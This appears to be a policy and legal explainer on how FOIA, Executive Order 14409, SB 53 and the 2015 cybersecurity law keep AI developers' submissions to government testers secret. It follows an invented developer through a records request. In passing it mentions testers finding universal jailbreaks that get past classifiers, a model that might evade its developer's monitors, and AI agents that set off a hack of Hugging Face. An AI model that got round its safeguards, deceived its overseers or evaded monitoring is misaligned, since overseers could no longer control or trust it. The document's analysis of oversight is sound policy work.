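# Confidentiality guarantees and public-records exemptions in government access to AI labs

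## What governments ask to see and what they promise in return

A confidentiality guarantee is a government's promise, made in a statute, order or contract, not to disclose what a company shares with it. A public-records exemption removes a class of government records from the public's right to request them. Tax offices, drug regulators and bank supervisors have long relied on both. Governments now offer them to developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems today.

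Governments seek access to AI labs because most of the evidence about a new model's dangers is held by the company that built it. Officials may want to test the model before customers get it, or to read what the company's own staff think could go wrong. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large developers to hand over some of this material. The federal government mostly requests it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, works by agreement with developers. Both governments offer secrecy in return, but there is dispute over how much that secrecy should cover.

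### What an overseer may want, and what a developer could lose

The most delicate request is for the model without its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse, say, to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator who tests only the safeguarded version learns how well the safeguards work, but little about what the model could do for a user who got past them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to see versions without safeguards as well, to put an upper bound on the risk. They have private auditors in mind, but government testers have the same need. In May 2026, CAISI's parent institute, NIST, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased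 models.

Government testers can have different levels of access to a model. At the most limited level, they send it questions remotely and read the answers. At the deepest level, they handle the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, or retrain it to see what changes. Anyone who stole the weights would have the product. Limited testing carries less risk, but it still leaves transcripts and scores in government files, and even the news that a model exists can be useful to competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new training run among the information a competitor would want.

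Their paper is also the best guide to the downsides of publishing internal risk assessments, because they examine what disclosing each type of information could do. For example, an assessment of the models a lab uses for its own research might cover how much computing power goes to those models, which tasks they perform, and how many of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Figures on computing power reveal research strategy, and a rival who saw a sharp shift towards internal use might speed up its own work. A list of tasks exposes proprietary workflows. A low rate of human review is less useful to a rival, but it invites questions from the public and regulators.

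Incident reports can be worse for a company, because they start from something that went wrong. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reports that they planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Outsiders reconstructing such an event depend heavily on the developer's records, which may include an attack method that still works, customers' names, or an admission that a plaintiff's lawyer could use.

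A leak of security details could hurt the public as much as the company. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour from the monitors and classifiers that catch violations. A developer can usually describe its training methods without revealing specific weaknesses, but a full description of a classifier would help anyone trying to evade it, possibly including a misaligned model. Outsiders still need to examine these defences. Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and British government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

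Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff, to verify what the documents contain and to cover subjects that nobody wrote down. An interview note might record a technical secret, but it might equally record an engineer's doubts about a decision to release. In that case the engineer most needs secrecy, and she may need her comments kept from her employer.

A developer that asks for confidentiality may be worried about rivals, attackers or its reputation, and the case for granting the request depends on which. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), documents about a company's internal structure have fairly low security sensitivity and carry mostly reputational risk. A columnist in the Financial Express makes the same distinction in *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, between protecting technical details and protecting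 a company from embarrassment.

A promise of confidentiality cannot protect a company from every harm that sharing information may cause. Reporting privately can spare a company bad publicity, as Charnock and colleagues observe, but the regulator may still object to what it reads. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, warns that companies in the federal review may face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. It also warns that federal systems that gather sensitive model details in one place could become a target for theft. A nondisclosure promise does not prevent theft, which is presumably why the executive order also includes requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk.

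### The tools of secrecy

Public-records laws, such as the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and California's Public Records Act, let anyone request a document from a public body, usually without giving a reason. The body must produce it unless an exemption applies. If a developer emails a risk assessment to an official, a journalist or a competitor can ordinarily request it.

An exemption from a public-records law means an agency does not have to release a document, but many exemptions still allow it to do so. A developer who wants certainty that the document will stay confidential also needs a rule that forbids disclosure.

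Trade-secret law is the most common reason for withholding a company's papers. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training technique that saves a lab months of work easily fits this definition, but unfavorable information does not qualify merely because the company wants to keep it private. Publication permanently ends a trade secret, so a developer has a legal as well as a commercial reason to obtain a promise of confidentiality before it shares anything.

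Nondisclosure terms in a contract limit who may see shared information and what they may say about it. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Private parties can agree to almost any such terms, but a public agency normally cannot sign away a duty that a records statute places on it.

Redaction removes passages from a document so that the rest can be published. How useful the result is to readers depends on whether they can tell what is missing. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer that redacts a safety document it must publish has to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential information from evaluators'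 reports as standard practice, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

Government officials, not developers, decide what is classified. They mark information whose release could damage national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. This can shut out even the developer. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies use a classified process to assess a model's cyber capabilities and share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* says developers should expect to have to ask the government whether their own models meet the threshold.

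### What a promise of secrecy can buy

A government can get three different things in exchange for a confidentiality guarantee, and people who defend these guarantees do not always specify which they mean.

One purpose of a confidentiality promise is to win consent to access that the government cannot compel. The executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a developer that dislikes the terms of the federal review can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists refusals by major developers among the possible gaps in coverage. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Companies may refuse for many reasons other than fear of disclosure, so the episode is evidence that access depended on consent,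 but not that a stronger promise would have secured it.

Depending on a developer's consent can also change what an overseer is willing to publish. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and said that their edits in response to OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Both are private nonprofits, but a government body that tests models by invitation would have the same incentive.

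The second thing is candour in reports that the government can compel. A statute can require a developer to submit a summary and can punish false statements, as SB 53 does, but it is much harder to legislate against a summary that is true, short and useless. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer that expects to publish findings about its own governance may choose not to look very hard in the first place. They suggest that confidential review can make developers less averse to scrutiny and lead to more open exchanges. This is plausible, but they also concede that outsiders without access to a lab's internal systems can hardly check whether its reports are accurate. If so, a government that offers confidentiality in return for candour may have trouble telling whether the reports it receives are candid.

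Finally, a legislator who wants mandatory reporting may add a public-records exemption so that companies will drop or soften their opposition to the bill. In the National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order*, the trade group's chief executive, Caleb Max, insisted that any framework must protect intellectual property. He was responding to an executive order, not bargaining over a statute, but a legislator who heard the same demand could offer an exemption to meet it.

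Each of these bargains needs its own evidence, because each would have a different effect. If guarantees secure developers' consent to testing, developers who lose them will turn testers away. If guarantees encourage candour, reports will become less detailed without them. If guarantees win acceptance of a bill, the effect will be visible in the lobbying before the vote, and the exemption may not improve what the government learns once the bill is law.

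### Four kinds of secret

The word "secrecy" also covers several things that a government could hide or publish separately:

- The rules of the oversight: what triggers a review, how long it lasts, and what officials may do with what they see. In August 2026 the White House decided against publishing its framework under the order, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies in the process would get the details.
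- Who takes part: which developers, which agencies, and which "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a model before its general release. The order contains no criteria for choosing those partners, as the lawyers note in A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.
- The results: what the testers found and how serious they think it is. CAISI, which the government has since renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.
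- The technical content: weights, training methods, the design of a classifier, a working attack.

The reasons for hiding technical content do not automatically apply to the rest. A rival learns nothing about a model's design from the number of days that officials may spend testing it. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right drew a similar distinction in a letter to the White House in September 2026. In the letter, which Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, they argued that the government has a duty to share "the parameters of the process". Brundage and colleagues similarly accept that the scope of a private audit should often stay confidential, but they argue that readers cannot interpret the results without knowing who did the assessment, when, why and how.

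This separation is not always clear, however. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what labs regard as crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. A finding that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards, for example, is both a result and technical content. Rules can also be sensitive. If they include the actual test questions, a developer could train its model to pass them, and in biology the answer key may itself be dangerous. Even a list of participants with dates could alert competitors to an unreleased model.

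People disagree about whether a government that must keep technical content secret must also keep the rules, participants and results secret. Defenders of broad guarantees think it should promise secrecy generously, because developers who fear exposure will share less, or nothing. Critics answer that outsiders cannot hold officials to account for rules and findings they cannot see. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Others take a middle position and would publish the rules, participants and results while withholding only the technical content. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar approach for internal deployments, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties.

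## How United States federal law keeps shared information secret

Federal law already settles some of this dispute by determining what an agency can withhold when someone requests a developer's papers. FOIA has nine exemptions, and companies rely mostly on two. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires or permits the agency to withhold. A few other laws restrict what officials may release on their own initiative, and under one Supreme Court decision the government may have to pay for breaking a promise of secrecy.

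### Whether a record exists

FOIA applies only to "agency records", so a request may fail before any exemption comes up. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that material is an agency record only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. To judge control, courts look at whether the agency can use or dispose of the material, whether its staff relied on it, and whether it became part of the agency's files, according to a National Law Review article about officials' chatbot conversations.

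In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that raw data from a federally funded study were not agency records, and so fell outside the Freedom of Information Act. Private doctors had used the grants to run a long study of diabetes treatments. The government had a right to inspect their data and take permanent custody of it, but had never exercised that right. The Act does not require an agency to acquire documents because a member of the public requests them.

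A developer may be able to keep documents outside FOIA by showing them to officials instead of sending them. Under *Forsham*, FOIA probably does not cover an internal risk assessment that officials read on a laptop in the developer's office without taking a copy. It probably does not cover a model's weights either, if the government's testers only query the model remotely. But if the officials take notes, use them at work and file them, the notes are probably agency records, and so is any report based on them.

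Keeping records outside an agency does not always exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, treated data tapes held by a contractor as agency records because the agency had closely supervised the work. Congress amended FOIA in 2007 to cover records that a contractor stores on an agency's behalf. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit held that work emails are not automatically exempt because they are kept in a private account.

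It is harder to tell whether automatic logs are agency records. In 2021, the D.C. Circuit held that officials' web-browsing histories were not, because the agencies had not used them and employees largely decided whether to keep them, according to the National Law Review. A log of every prompt that CAISI sends to a model would be more likely to qualify, since the testers would presumably rely on it to write their findings.

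Reading on site also has a drawback for the government, because officials have no copy of the risk assessment to check if an incident six months later raises a new question about it.

### Exemption 4 and the word "confidential"

Once a record exists, a developer will usually look to Exemption 4 to keep it secret. The exemption covers trade secrets, but the D.C. Circuit defined that term narrowly for FOIA in a 1983 case about medical devices. Under that definition, a trade secret is a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. A training recipe could qualify, but a risk assessment usually would not, so its owner has to show that it is commercial and "confidential", a word that FOIA does not define.

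For 45 years most courts used a definition of "confidential" that the D.C. Circuit adopted in *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974). A conservation group wanted financial records that companies running concessions in national parks had filed with the government. The court held that such information was confidential if its release was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future, or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. A company could not meet this test merely because it disliked publicity.

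The same court relaxed the test for voluntary submissions in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), which is probably the closest precedent for voluntary AI testing. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities set up a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to study safety problems. The institute wrote reports on incidents at the plants, drawing on candid accounts from plant employees. It gave copies to the Commission on condition that the Commission not release them without the institute's consent. An advocacy group then requested the reports.

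The full court ruled for the regulator by seven votes to four. It held that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The *National Parks* test still applied to information that the government had compelled. The requesters objected that an agency and an industry could now agree to label submissions voluntary, even where the agency had the power to demand them. The majority answered that FOIA does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Even if that reading of FOIA is right, the ruling gave an agency that wanted to avoid disclosure a reason to request information instead of ordering companies to provide it.

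In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court discarded the requirement of substantial competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store nationwide received in food stamps. After a trial, a district judge ordered the data released because the retailers had not shown that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, holding that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

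The words "at least" leave open whether information stays confidential if the government gave no assurance. The Court did not need to decide that, because the retailers had received one. In guidance later that year, the Justice Department told agencies that an assurance can be express or implied, and that an agency's past treatment of similar material can imply one. The department's view was that a submitter could not expect confidentiality if officials had indicated that they would publish the information. The D.C. Circuit applied *Argus* to Boeing's safety papers in *Flyers Rights v. FAA* (2023).

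*Argus* gives nondisclosure terms a new use as good evidence that a developer shared its papers under an assurance of confidentiality. The developer's own habits also matter under the decision. If it never publishes its internal risk assessments, that helps make them confidential, even when they contain little that a rival could use.

The exemption also requires information to be "commercial", which limits what a developer can keep secret. In a 2023 case about the companies supplying drugs for federal executions, the D.C. Circuit held that fear of commercial damage from disclosure is not enough by itself to make information commercial. An engineer's technical account of a product would usually meet this requirement, but it is less clear that her complaint about how managers reached a decision would.

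Exemption 4 also requires that the government "obtained" the information from someone outside it. This is a problem for model testing, because scores from tests CAISI runs itself do not come from the developer. Courts let agencies withhold passages in their own reports that would reveal what a company supplied, but the exemption does not automatically cover everything an official writes about a company's product.

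### The foreseeable-harm rule

Congress made withholding harder in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016. Even when an exemption applies, an agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure.

Courts have disagreed about what this adds to Exemption 4. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a federal judge in California reasoned that the exemption protects the privacy of the information, which disclosure always destroys, so an agency only has to show that the information is confidential. The same year, a judge in Washington required an agency to explain how release would cause genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests.

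The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, came closer to the stricter view in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). A journalist wanted documents from the approval of a drug for muscular dystrophy. The court held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so an agency has to foresee harm to those interests to withhold documents. It then found that the drug company's competitors could profit from the documents and allowed the FDA to withhold them.

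*Seife* restores part of the requirement to show competitive harm that *Argus* removed, which matters most for embarrassing material. A developer can easily explain how a rival would use its classifier's design, but it would have more trouble doing the same for an email in which a manager calls a safety test a formality.

An agency may be able to avoid the foreseeable-harm rule, however. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose much of the information that Exemption 4 covers. If the Act counts as a law prohibiting disclosure, the agency need not foresee harm, and the 2016 reform would have little effect on commercial secrets.

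### Exemption 3 and the 2015 cybersecurity law

A developer that wants more certainty than Exemption 4 offers needs a federal statute that protects its kind of information. Exemption 3 exempts information from FOIA disclosure under another statute if that statute leaves the agency no discretion over withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or identifies particular types of material to be withheld. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, a statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3.

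Exemption 3 requires a statute, so neither Executive Order 14409 nor a contract with CAISI can make it cover the models that developers submit under the order. The president can arrange for officials to classify information, which has its own exemption, but a promise to keep unclassified papers private needs another legal basis.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is such a statute for cybersecurity. It encourages companies to give the government "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Indicators include information needed to describe a security vulnerability or a way of exploiting one. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a cyber threat.

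Federal law gives shared information unusually strong protection. The U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold it from the public "without discretion" and exempts it from state and local records laws. A company that shares information keeps its trade-secret protection and can designate the information as proprietary. The government may use it only for listed purposes, such as finding vulnerabilities, responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. With limited exceptions, federal and state officials may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, but they may draw on it when writing rules about cyber threats to information systems.

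This last restriction goes well beyond keeping information from the public, because an official who received evidence of a weakness under the Act could be unable to use it in an ordinary enforcement action against the company that supplied it.

Agencies rarely cite the Act to refuse FOIA requests. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* records eight uses in fiscal year 2025, all by the Justice Department itself, compared with more than 56,000 for the statute on visa records. The low count may mean that few people ask for threat data, so it is weak evidence of how much companies value the protection.

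Congress also set the Act to expire after ten years, and it has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to official guidance cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The first extension changed only the expiry date, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* on Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. A second extension ran to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding law then moved the date to 11 December.

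The Act was therefore still in force at the start of December 2026, but due to expire within days. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate's version stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that negotiations on the defence bill were continuing in early December, and that party leaders were considering combining it with a funding bill.

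During the first lapse, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised that information shared before the expiry date kept its protection, but that information shared during the lapse would not be protected. Congress can make an extension retroactive, but a company deciding whether to send a file during a lapse cannot know whether Congress will.

This uncertainty directly affects the government's AI plans. Executive Order 14409 also set up GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and agencies coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in a suit seeking the unpublished federal framework, quotes a senior official as saying that without the 2015 Act "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

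The Act is a poor fit for model evaluations in general, though. Congress plainly had in mind things like a flaw in a web server, not a finding that a model can help design a pathogen, and many AI findings fall somewhere between the two. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. The House bill would add a definition of AI, but that alone would not make every safety report a cyber threat indicator.

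Congress has written more tailored protections, such as a statute covering information from semiconductor manufacturers. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, cited that statute 28 times in the same fiscal year, according to the Department of Justice's list.

### Restrictions on voluntary disclosure

Because most FOIA exemptions only permit withholding, a developer may worry about an official who could refuse a request but would rather publish.

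The Trade Secrets Act, the main restraint on disclosure by officials, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information unless the law authorises it. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which allows agencies to withhold commercial secrets. The Trade Secrets Act therefore requires agencies to withhold most of those secrets unless a statute or a valid regulation authorises release.

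The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. Chrysler had tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports on the make-up of the company's workforce. The Court found that the company could instead challenge the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit, because the plaintiff wants to prevent disclosure. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to warn companies before a release that could cause them substantial competitive harm, so that they have time to object.

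The requester is in a weaker position. Foster (2026), in *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions*, argues that agencies often justify redactions with boilerplate and give a full explanation only when someone sues. In court, agencies usually have to produce a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. The government received about 1.5 million requests in fiscal year 2024, but requesters filed only 889 lawsuits in calendar year 2024. Judges therefore review very few refusals, although the gap does not measure wrongful secrecy, because many of those requests will have caused no dispute.

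Another statute can protect the government's own test results, which Exemption 4 does not cover. Federal laboratories can sign cooperative research and development agreements to work on projects with companies. The statute protects the confidential information that the company brings. It also lets the laboratory protect results of the joint work for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had a company supplied them. This is useful to an AI developer, because a government tester may discover something sensitive that the developer never knew. But protecting the results is optional, and the statute applies only to work done under such an agreement. According to the Department of Justice's list, agencies cited the statute 12 times in fiscal year 2025, and none of those citations came from the Commerce Department.

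### When breaking a promise costs money

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that weakened earlier secrecy protections. Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data that were expensive to produce. A 1978 amendment let the agency disclose much of these data and use them to assess competitors' products. Monsanto argued that the government had taken its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

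The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, and then looked at what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- **Before the 1972 amendments:** the law promised pesticide makers no secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking. The Court did not accept the Trade Secrets Act as a substitute for such a promise.
- **From 1972 to 1978:** the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so breaking it could be a taking.
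- **After the 1978 amendment took effect:** companies knew the new terms when they applied to sell a pesticide. Submitting data on those terms gave them no claim.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the disclosure. Its remedy was to ask for compensation afterwards.

Congress can therefore offer AI developers secrecy now and withdraw it for future submissions without paying compensation. If it withdrew secrecy for trade secrets that developers had already submitted, the government could owe them large compensation. The *Monsanto* decision relied on an explicit guarantee in a statute, so a developer that relied only on an executive order or an official's letter would have a weaker takings claim. It might still sue for breach of contract if it had signed an enforceable agreement. The case concerned trade secrets, so it would not help a company whose only loss was embarrassment.

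### One invented report, followed through the law

Imagine a developer called Harrow that lets CAISI test an unreleased model in November 2026, under a cooperative research agreement with a confidentiality clause. While the tests are running, Harrow also reports an unpatched flaw that the model has found in widely used web-server software, following the procedures of the 2015 Act. CAISI's testers visit Harrow's office, read an internal risk assessment on a laptop and take notes. They then write an unclassified report with five sensitive parts:

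1. Harrow's description of the classifier that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks.
2. CAISI's scores for the model on a set of hacking tasks.
3. A prompt, which CAISI discovered, that gets past the classifier.
4. The details of the web-server flaw.
5. A paragraph recording that Harrow's safety staff wanted to delay the release.

In January 2027, a journalist asks for the report and everything the testers read. CAISI has no copy of the risk assessment, so under *Forsham* it probably doesn't have to produce that document. The report and the testers' notes are agency records, and CAISI has to examine them passage by passage, because FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material.

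The classifier description is easy to withhold. It passes the *Argus* test because Harrow supplied it, keeps it private and received an assurance of confidentiality. CAISI can also foresee harm from releasing it, since a competitor could copy the design. Even if an official wanted to release it, the Trade Secrets Act would prohibit it.

The web-server flaw is also safe from disclosure, because CAISI must withhold it under Exemption 3. That protection should survive even if Congress had let the 2015 Act expire on 11 December, because Harrow shared the flaw before then.

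The scores are harder to protect because CAISI produced them itself, so Exemption 4 covers them only as far as they reveal something Harrow supplied. Under the research agreement statute, CAISI could protect them for up to five years if they would have been confidential commercial information had they come from Harrow. They probably would have been, because the model was unreleased. Without a research agreement, the journalist would have a decent chance of getting them.

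The prompt that defeats the classifier raises the same problem, and its release could harm the public more. The research agreement is again the better protection. Harrow might call the prompt a cyber threat indicator under the 2015 Act, but CAISI found it, so Harrow did not share it with the government. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a filter on a chatbot's answers as a security control.

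Courts could easily disagree about whether the paragraph on the safety staff can be withheld. It came from Harrow, which had kept it private, but the journalist could argue that an internal disagreement is not commercial information and that the only foreseeable harm is to Harrow's reputation. Harrow would reply that the passage reveals its release plans. CAISI might also withhold it as part of the government's deliberations, if officials were still deciding what to do about the model.

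If CAISI decided to release that paragraph, it would normally notify Harrow, which could object and then bring a reverse-FOIA suit. If CAISI refused, the journalist could appeal within the agency and then sue, and CAISI would have to justify the redaction to a judge. She might get the paragraph and the test dates but not get the scores until November 2031.

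## The records exemptions in SB 53 and other state laws

A federal agency normally has to review a developer's papers passage by passage before it can refuse to release them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, settles much of this in advance. It requires AI developers to publish some safety documents and send others to the state, and it exempts nearly everything they send from the California Public Records Act. Whether the public can learn about a risk therefore depends mostly on which document describes it.

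### What developers publish

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The framework includes the developer's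 danger thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights and approach to risks from internal use. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

Every frontier developer also has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report is mainly a product description that gives the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

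As enacted, SB 53 does not require developers to disclose what their evaluators agreed to keep confidential, so nondisclosure terms can themselves stay secret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a draft that would have required developers to reveal any limits on an evaluator's freedom to tell the public or government officials about its assessment.

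SB 53 requires the transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Internal use does not count as deployment, and neither does giving the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without having to publish a report on it.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. The developer decides what to redact, and outsiders have little chance to contest it. A FOIA requester can appeal against a redaction, sue, and usually get a Vaughn index, but a reader of a redacted framework has none of these rights, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per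 violation.

SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years but does not specify how the Attorney General would get it. He could presumably subpoena it during an investigation, but he would first need some reason to suspect that the developer had redacted too much.

### What goes to the state in confidence

Most of the confidential material goes to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 exempts three classes of report from the Public Records Act:

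| Exempt report | Who makes it | Deadline | Who else in government may receive it under SB 53 | Annual public-sector summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | 15 days after a developer discovers the incident | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Yes, from Cal OES |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | No one listed | No |
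| Covered-employee report | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | None | Same as for incident reports | Yes, from the Attorney General |

A critical safety incident usually has to involve actual harm. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. Even if no harm results, it also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

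This leaves out many incidents that the public might expect a state to hear about. A thief could copy a model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody got hurt. A break-in by AI agents at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, would count only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic damage or involved a kind of deception the law covers.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 exempts incident reports submitted to Cal OES, so its text does not cover this warning. Police could probably still withhold the warning under the Public Records Act's exemption for investigative files.

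The incident report may be very short. Cal OES has to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. The exemption covers all of this. It also covers reports from members of the public, although they and the developers can still publish their own accounts.

Secrecy about internal use matters more because outsiders have little chance of finding anything out themselves. Once a company releases a model, customers, academics and rivals can test it, and some will publish what they find. Only employees, and perhaps a few invited testers, see a model used in-house. That model may be writing code for its successor, with access to systems that no customer's copy could reach.

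SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives them some latitude, because the law does not directly require assessments at particular times or by a particular method. It requires each developer to describe its approach to these risks in its framework and to follow that framework, so a developer that commits to few assessments will have few to summarise.

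Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer in the federal example, finishes a model in January and uses it for its own research until releasing it in October. On the default schedule, Cal OES would receive about three summaries. The public would have Harrow's general framework and, in October, a transparency report. If Harrow had discovered in March that the model sometimes evaded its monitors, the October report might mention it in a sentence, after seven more months of internal use.

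Covered-employee reports need secrecy for a different reason. Publishing one could identify the employee to her employer. SB 53 protects employees who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. But the exemption applies to the whole report, so the state can also withhold what the employee wrote about the company, even if nobody could trace it to her.

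Outside evaluators have less protection. The July draft would have barred developers from using contracts to keep an evaluation firm from taking serious concerns to the Attorney General. The final law omits that provision and excludes contractors from its whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis written for a September hearing, points out that this exclusion covers auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. These outsiders are also the most likely to see a model before its release.

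### What the exemption adds to ordinary records law

Cal OES could have kept many of these records secret without a special exemption. The Public Records Act already lets agencies withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. It also incorporates the trade-secret privilege in California's Evidence Code, which does not apply if it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Under both rules, an agency must consider each record individually and release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

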